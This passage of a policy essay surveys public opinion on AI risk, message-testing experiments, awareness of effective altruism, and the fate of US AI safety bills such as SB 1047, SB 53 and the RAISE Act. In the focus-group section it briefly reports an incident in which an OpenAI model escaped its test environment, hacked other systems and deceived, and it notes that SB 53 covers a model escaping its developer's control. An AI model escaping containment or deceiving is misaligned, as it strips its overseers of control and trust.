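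Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported in February that 63% held this view, and AP-NORC found 64% seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents were recorded as "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everybody. Among people who gave an opinion, the figure was 75% in the Pew survey (63 out of 84) and 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Because of this difference, the two polls don't show whether Americans' views changed over those seven months.

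The same caution applies to comparisons with 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that so many academics signed, which calls for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks Rethink Priorities, the group that surveys effective altruists, put the statement to about 2,400 American adults, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. In a YouGov poll that April, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figures of 46%, 59%, 63% and 73% can't be read as a rising trend because they come from four different questions about concern, priorities and likelihood.

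### Trends and other countries

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and there are few of them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 34% of respondents in March said AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said it would do more harm. In September the figures were 34% and 53%. The two-point drop is well within sampling error, even though the September warnings came between the two surveys. Most of the worsening in expectations happened earlier, since the poll had already found in March that more people expected harm than a year before.

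In an annual survey for Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the last year, opinion worsened most among young adults. Overall, opinion has roughly returned to where it was when ChatGPT was new, although a poll taken only in 2025 and 2026 would show a sharp turn against AI.

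Public feeling about AI may have grown stronger. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Angry people are more likely than people who are only worried to write to a senator or attend a planning meeting, so this rise could matter more politically than a shift of a few points in the share who think AI is harmful.

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, tied with Italy for the highest share. The median was 34%, and South Korea's share was only 16%. Because the question was about daily life, people who weren't mainly concerned may still want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe.

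An Australian survey allows a closer comparison with the 2023 statement. In early 2024, Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jessica Graham asked 1,141 Australians whether preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 80% agreed, about 20 points more than in the American survey. Differences in the sample or the answer options could explain some of the gap, but the result makes it hard to attribute public concern to American politics or Californian money.

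### Why some people disagreed

Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, so the people who disagreed may tell us more. Rethink Priorities put the extinction statement to a new sample and asked everyone to explain their answer. Of these respondents, 31.2% disagreed, or roughly 330 people. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts their explanations by theme, and a single comment could contain more than one theme.

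| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| The worry comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

The last column multiplies the second by 31.2% to show how common each objection was among all respondents. Only about one person in fourteen answered the statement by saying that AI would not cause extinction. More would surely have said so if asked directly, since people writing a sentence or two give the first reason that occurs to them, but it wasn't what came to mind for most of them.

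Many readers instead objected to the statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others thought climate change would destroy us first, and younger people raised competing priorities more often than older ones (43% against 28%). The comparison was meant to make AI risk sound respectable, but it made the risk sound less respectable to these readers. Some of them might well have supported a law on AI safety that didn't mention nuclear war.

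Some of the people who said "not yet" in 2023 thought the technology was too weak. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another said that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". AI has improved since then, which gives them reason to reconsider. A few others thought that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it to do, a belief Wiener argued against in 1959.

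None of the people Rethink Priorities mentions objected that AI safety was only an effective altruist concern. Journalists, officials and academics often make this objection, but it doesn't seem to have occurred to ordinary people who disagreed.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In all the results so far, the pollster had just brought up AI. AI scores very low on salience, a separate measure of how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) shows which issues voters picked from a list as the biggest and second-biggest facing the country.

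| Issue | Biggest issue | Biggest or second-biggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
| Political corruption | 17% | 30% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | 22% |
| Immigration | 10% | 18% |
| Healthcare | 5% | 13% |
| Environment and climate change | 2% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |
| Taxes | 1% | 4% |
| Abortion | 1% | 2% |

AI got the same 4% in Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). It does worse still when people aren't given a list to choose from. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In July 2026, the category nearest to AI, the advance of computers and technology, got less than half a percent (Gallup, 2026). Its highest figure in the recent columns of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is 1%.

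These numbers are surprising given that 17% of respondents in Politico's poll thought it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. Even if every voter who told Puck that AI was the biggest issue held that view, they would make up only about one in eight of the people who do. The polls were two months apart and sampled slightly different groups, but that can't explain the whole difference. Some people presumably pick "almost certain" to express alarm or distrust of technology companies, without having worked out what it would mean. Others may believe it but think voting can't do anything about it. Theusch told Ortutay and Sanders that he had no way to control where AI was going.

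Senior congressional staff mostly don't expect AI to be among voters' top concerns. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centers together got 6%, with almost no difference between the parties. A member of Congress whose staff believe this can ignore AI safety with little risk of losing votes, while taking it up could bring serious opposition from a well-funded industry.

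Polls that ask voters to choose from a list of issues can understate AI's importance, because worries about AI may be counted under other issues. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of adults said AI would reduce the number of jobs. A voter who fears for a job because of AI may well choose "jobs and the economy", and one who blames a data center for an electricity bill may choose the cost of living. These voters could support a politician who promised to act on AI, though not necessarily on the dangers that safety researchers study.

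An issue can matter politically even if few people rank it first. Abortion got only 2% in Puck's July poll, yet American politicians still treat it as important. Such rankings don't measure how strongly a minority will organize around an issue. But abortion has had large organizations, single-issue voters and opposed party platforms for half a century, and AI safety in 2026 has nothing comparable. The three Puck polls also came before the September warnings, so AI may have risen somewhat in the rankings by election day.

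### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Very few people who are concerned about AI know what effective altruism is, though we might expect a fair number to know if their concern depended on it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, and 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up, which suggests that the 12% figure is too high.

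If the same share of people who don't know the movement would claim to know it anyway, we can correct the first figure with the second:

true awareness = (claimed − false claims) / (1 − false claims) = (0.12 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 4%

Even that is probably too high, because "effective" and "altruism" are familiar words, while the made-up phrase is awkward, so fewer people would falsely claim to know it. As a better check, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain the term. On a lenient reading of the explanations, 1–2% knew what it meant, and on a strict reading 1% or fewer did. Only 5% claimed to know "longtermism", a smaller share than for the made-up phrase. About as many people claimed to know of Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom as of a made-up person.

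Higher figures in the press come from polls without such checks. YouGov once reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* explains why that is very unlikely. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey in which 6,130 people answered a similar question. About 19% claimed to know the movement, and the share fell to 2.6% after the strictest checks. That survey predates FTX's collapse, but later surveys found no surge in awareness. By 2025, 20% of people had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, a larger share than could have known of effective altruism, the philosophy he professed.

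If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, people who know what effective altruism is account for at most two of those 63 percentage points. This disproves the literal claim that only effective altruists are worried. It doesn't disprove David Sacks's claim that effective altruist donors manufactured the worry, since people can pick up an idea from a news report without knowing who paid for the research behind it. Testing his claim would require tracing where worried people got the idea, which a poll on awareness of the movement can't show.

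Most of the few people who know the movement like it. In 2025, 65–70% of them had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. These percentages come from only about 56 people (1% of 5,600), so the margin of error is about 13 points. *Pulse 2024* found 51% positive and 38% negative among those who passed the strict test, but the difference between the two years could easily be chance. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement less favorably, at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't.

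Rethink Priorities also read a short description of effective altruism, which mentioned global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI, to people who didn't know the movement. Of these people, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. The description was favorable, written by people close to the movement, and left out FTX and the movement's ties to AI companies. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50% against 67%), and their opinion had dropped more than most since the previous year. People gave these answers almost a year and a half before the Trump administration's campaign against the movement in September 2026.

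## Experiments on messages, labels and messengers

Polls can't show what changes people's minds, because people who have heard different things about AI also differ in other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads which message, so that on average the groups differ only in what they read. The largest set of experiments on AI risk tests the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm.

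### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The researchers ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets of headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

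Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
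|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harm would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
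| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In Study 2, only one of the seven ratings of present harm fell, though all seven should have fallen if extinction stories distracted people. That drop just missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample in Study 3. The unadjusted P-value for the repeat, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop of more than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Half of the Study 2 sample was British, which might explain why the two results differ so much.

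The ratings were an easy test in one respect, because a person can rate every harm nine out of ten, but no person, let alone a legislature, can attend to everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people come to see AI systems as human, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are being diverted.

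The spring of 2023 offers a rough substitute for an experiment on how foundations and parliaments respond to headlines, which nobody can assign to them at random. Between the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March and the extinction statement in May, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Later that year, someone in AI governance who was closer to the existential-risk side than the ethics side looked for signs that ethics had lost out.

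One test used Google searches for 14 ethics topics, researchers and organizations. After controlling for general interest in AI, more searching about existential risk was associated with more interest in two of them, the linguist Emily Bender and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and with less interest in copyright (by 0.3 standard deviations) and "AI ethics" (by 0.1). The other ten estimates were too uncertain to show an association in either direction. The model also assumes that no hidden event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe for a year when AI was constantly in the news.

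The grant records are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the publicity about AI causing human extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also increased its yearly support for DAIR, Gebru's institute. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These groups might have received even more without that publicity, but they clearly didn't lose their funding.

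The British summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which left ethics researchers with only the one on democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is a reasonable division of labor.

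### Extinction, jobs or children

Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract people, it may not persuade them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message was shown about 3,500 times in total.

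Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Mental health and inequality ranked below these, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one has to finish last even if all 18 would persuade people. Without a group that read nothing, Trippenbach and colleagues can't tell whether the extinction messages moved people a little, not at all or in the wrong direction. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so a single unpopular line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for the mental-health theme.

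They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor intuition for exponential growth and lack of personal experience of an AI takeover, but acknowledge that they didn't test these explanations. They also found a problem with the winning theme. People in focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

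Rethink Priorities tested wording more directly by asking roughly 1,400 American adults how much they would like a movement devoted to each of several causes. Half read that the movement would make advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and half that it would work to prevent threats that could cause human extinction. Across the causes, the more dramatic descriptions were generally less popular, though the gap varied a lot. People liked pandemic preparedness just as much when the description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Catastrophic language may put people off less when it describes dangers they have lived through.

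Experiments with a control group can measure how much a message changes people's views. Brewer and Wilson helped run an early one that used single-sentence messages. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it could "spell the end of humanity" and bring other dangers, 59% among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among those who read neither.

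A longer text had a larger effect. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a 405-word mock news article on how AI could harm jobs, health care, public safety and schools. They rated AI's likely effects 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than 1,330 people who had read only a definition of AI. Their support for federal regulation rose by just 0.2 points. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article but had no such rule for the control group, so some of the difference could come from comparing careful readers with everyone.

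Extinction arguments may need still more time to persuade people. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. But the participants had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the second set of answers came just after they had heard the argument.

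Asking people whether a message has changed their minds provides even weaker evidence, because they can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Who gives the warning

An ideal test of messengers changes only the name attached to a message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came close to this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read that AI was either good or bad for the environment, and that the information came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

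The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The rating differed by about 50 points between the negative and positive texts. The negative text also raised support for regulating AI companies' environmental impact by about 5 points on a similar scale. Although it covered only energy and emissions, it made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, which was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

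Messengers may still matter. Most of the suspicion about AI warnings falls on people who are selling AI or running for office, and the scientist and the journalist were doing neither.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with a wider range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read a mock social-media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A difference the size of the one Brodeur and colleagues found would be far too small to detect.

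American evidence about company heads comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the July script, participants heard that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

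In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and many were horrified. Conservatives now found catastrophe plausible too. But Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script and recruited new participants, so we can't attribute the whole change to the story. A randomized version would be cheap and well worth running, because people can judge a real incident without trusting anyone's forecast.

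*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, instead showed voters unattributed quotations from public figures including Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Altman and Marc Andreessen. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with the quotations from the Pope and Hawley than with Andreessen's. Removing the names was a good way to find out which arguments people like, but it can't show whether a warning is more persuasive when people know it is the Pope's. Showing the names to half the sample would have tested that.

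*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance) in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for beneficial uses of AI. Campaigners couldn't honestly use such a message to say that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, because scientists don't agree that it will. They could say only that many scientists see a serious chance of one, which is less catchy.

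### Party cues

Many voters take their view of an unfamiliar policy from the parties. Ma and Miles (2025) tested this with a hypothetical American free-trade agreement, randomly varying which party supported it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. If the same is true of AI rules, a bill that most Republicans like could lose many of them once it becomes known as a Democratic bill.

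Daily polling offers a hint of this. *Support for AI Development*, a tracking project begun in 2024, found that average Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. People may trust a powerful technology more when their party is in power. But many other things changed that winter, including which technology executives appeared with the president-elect.

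*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Participants then answered several questions, including whether to stop developing powerful AI immediately. This tests how people react to a party's misconduct. To measure how a sponsor's party affects support for AI safety, a researcher would have to describe the same safety bill to everyone and change only the party of its sponsors.

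### The effective altruism label

No good published study tests whether people reject an argument for AI safety when they learn it comes from effective altruists. The closest is another Rethink Priorities pilot, in which about 2,100 Americans rated several ideas connected with the movement. One group saw only the ideas' names, such as "effective altruism", another saw only descriptions, and a third saw both.

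The names alone mostly did worse than the descriptions, because more people gave a neutral answer to a term they didn't recognize. Adding a description helped nearly every name except "longtermism", which did badly in all three groups. With about 700 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect differences of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. But the pilot paired the movement's name with a description of the movement, and participants didn't read any arguments about AI.

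In a third pilot, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. They liked AI safety slightly more than effective altruism and far more than longtermism. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% would choose even the second-least popular idea over longtermism. Before releasing the results, it invited people to bet on six of the comparisons. Bettors favored the wrong answer in four, for example by expecting "effective giving" to beat AI safety. Campaigners should probably test their wording even when they feel sure the public will like it.

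Open Philanthropy, one of Rethink Priorities' funders, has an interest in the answer. In April 2024 it recommended a grant of $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*.

A proper test of the label could give everyone the same short argument for independent safety tests of powerful AI systems, in one of four versions:

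- The author is "a researcher".
- The author is "a researcher in the effective altruism movement".
- The author is the same, and a neutral sentence explains what the movement is.
- The author is the same, and a critic adds that Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's main donors.

The last two versions are necessary because few Americans know the movement, so researchers who used only its name could wrongly conclude that the association is harmless. Participants would then say whether they support a specific rule, and could send a message to their representative.

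For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.1, or about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, takes about 1,570 people per version, or about 6,300 for all four. Finding out whether the label's effect differs by that much between Democrats and Republicans takes four times as many, or about 25,000. Researchers could roughly halve these numbers by asking the main question both before and after the message, if the two answers correlate at about 0.7. They could also check that a single reading session can shift opinions at all, as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) did by giving one group a packet of "Doomsday" articles.

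The public may also be the wrong group to study, since the dismissal comes mostly from officials, journalists and academics. An experiment on 300 congressional staff, split between two versions, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it is not unreasonable to look for one among people who have already heard the movement attacked by name.

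### From opinions to actions

Nearly all these researchers measured opinions within minutes of a single message. Voters hear many messages over months, including some from the other side, and the effects of political messages usually fade. Engagious tested an opposing script with promises about health, food and economic growth, but by its own account the script contained many weak arguments, and an industry campaign would presumably make stronger ones.

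Changing people's opinions may do nothing to change their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the effects on attitudes and on behavior were correlated. They compared eight strategies for getting people to act, and all eight worked better than the strategy that had been best at changing attitudes. If the same holds for human campaigners, a safety group that chooses its message by asking people how worried they feel could easily choose the wrong one.

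*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial scheduled to run from August to November 2026, may provide better evidence on behavior. It asks participants to divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. The same design would also be a tougher test of the distraction argument, because dividing a fixed sum forces people to choose, while a rating scale does not.

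Much of the existing message testing comes from groups that want a particular result. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. The experiments measured support for a party, so the videos could succeed without making anyone favor a safety rule. The example script opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and promises people new jobs, health care and protected housing.

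ITIF, a technology-policy think tank with corporate donors, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis and is nowhere near mainstream economists' estimates. ITIF has its own reasons to dislike the message, but the objection is fair. The experiments measured the videos' effect on viewers, and a false claim can have a large effect until someone checks it.

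## American bills and elections, 2023 to 2026

Votes and donations are better evidence than polls or message ratings of how far support for AI safety extends beyond effective altruism, because people risk nothing by answering a pollster or rating a message. A legislator who votes for a safety bill risks angering a rich industry, and a donor who backs that legislator gives up money. However, a politician can support a bill for several reasons at once.

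Strict rules for advanced AI had early supporters in both parties. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license companies that develop the most advanced models. Neither was an effective altruist. Congress never passed their plan, and the first big fight over an AI safety law took place in California.

### SB 1047 and the effective altruist label

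Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a weapon or cyberattack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could sue developers who did not comply.

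In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; Encode, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which mainly campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

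The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They mainly objected that developers of open models can't control what other people do with those models, and that the bill regulated models by size when the danger depends on how people use them.

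Some opponents also called SB 1047 an effective altruist project. They pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and said that its director, Dan Hendrycks, had effectively written the bill. Hendrycks had also co-founded a company that could have profited from safety testing, and gave up his shares after critics publicized this. These links were real, but some opponents went further and claimed that almost everyone outside the movement opposed the bill. The support of an actors' union and a women's organization contradicts that claim.

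Polls did not clearly show whether Californians supported the bill. A group that favored regulation found between 59% and 70% support, while the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, worded its question differently and found 28%.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He didn't mention effective altruism. The effective altruist label may have influenced him privately, but his stated objections and the state's economic interest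 are enough to explain the veto.

### What changed in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

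In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Their version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law.

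| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (as agreed at signing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
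| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's. Both governors rejected the safety community's remedy but accepted its worry about catastrophe, which the new laws still address. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it includes a model escaping its developer's control.

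Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the coalition changed less than the text. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called it a step in the right direction. Weaker duties are the simplest explanation for the outcomes in both California and New York. Losing its best-known effective altruist sponsor may have helped SB 53, but New York is evidence against this, because Bores and Gounardes remained the RAISE Act's authors throughout and the governor asked for changes to the text.

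Illinois has since followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common subjects of the three states' laws.

### The 99 to 1 vote

None of these laws could have taken effect if Congress had passed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That May, the House of Representatives approved President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the clause so that states regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money.

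State officials objected first. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the clause, as did 260 state legislators from all 50 states and, in late June, 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, joined by bereaved parents, wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Musicians wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's, which protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed the clause from the right, mostly because they distrusted large technology companies.

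Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, provided they did not place an undue burden on AI systems. Child-safety groups thought this condition would make the exemption worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the whole moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

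The 99 votes to remove the clause greatly exaggerate the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, since by then nobody gained anything by going on record for the losing side. Republicans held 53 seats, so Blackburn needed only three other Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus to win. The moratorium's supporters could not hold their own party together, but the vote is not evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

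Concern about catastrophic risk probably played a minor part in the moratorium's defeat. Safety groups lobbied against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei wrote an article opposing it in the *New York Times*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is close to a safety argument. But most senators talked about children, artists and states' rights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't yet law, so no state had a major catastrophic-risk law to defend. People worried about catastrophe still gained a great deal from the defeat, though others were mostly responsible for it.

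### Pre-emption after the moratorium

The moratorium was an unusually blunt form of pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, because it offered almost no federal rules in their place. In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill. In December, Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband grants.

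An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has long worked on surveillance and consumer privacy, has made this argument against every attempt at pre-emption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House also asked Congress for a law. Its framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to the trade publication Biometric Update. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could decide where data centers may go. These exceptions cover much of what the 2025 coalition had fought for. If they satisfy child-safety groups and state officials, people worried about catastrophe will have fewer allies in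 defending the frontier laws.

So far, many of those allies have stayed. On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They asked for binding federal standards, independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Common Sense Media and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies. Signing a letter takes little effort, and these groups might accept a weaker deal if Congress offered strong protection for children. Still, such groups had mostly opposed pre-emption in 2025 for their own reasons, and in this letter they themselves warned of catastrophe.

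### The super PACs

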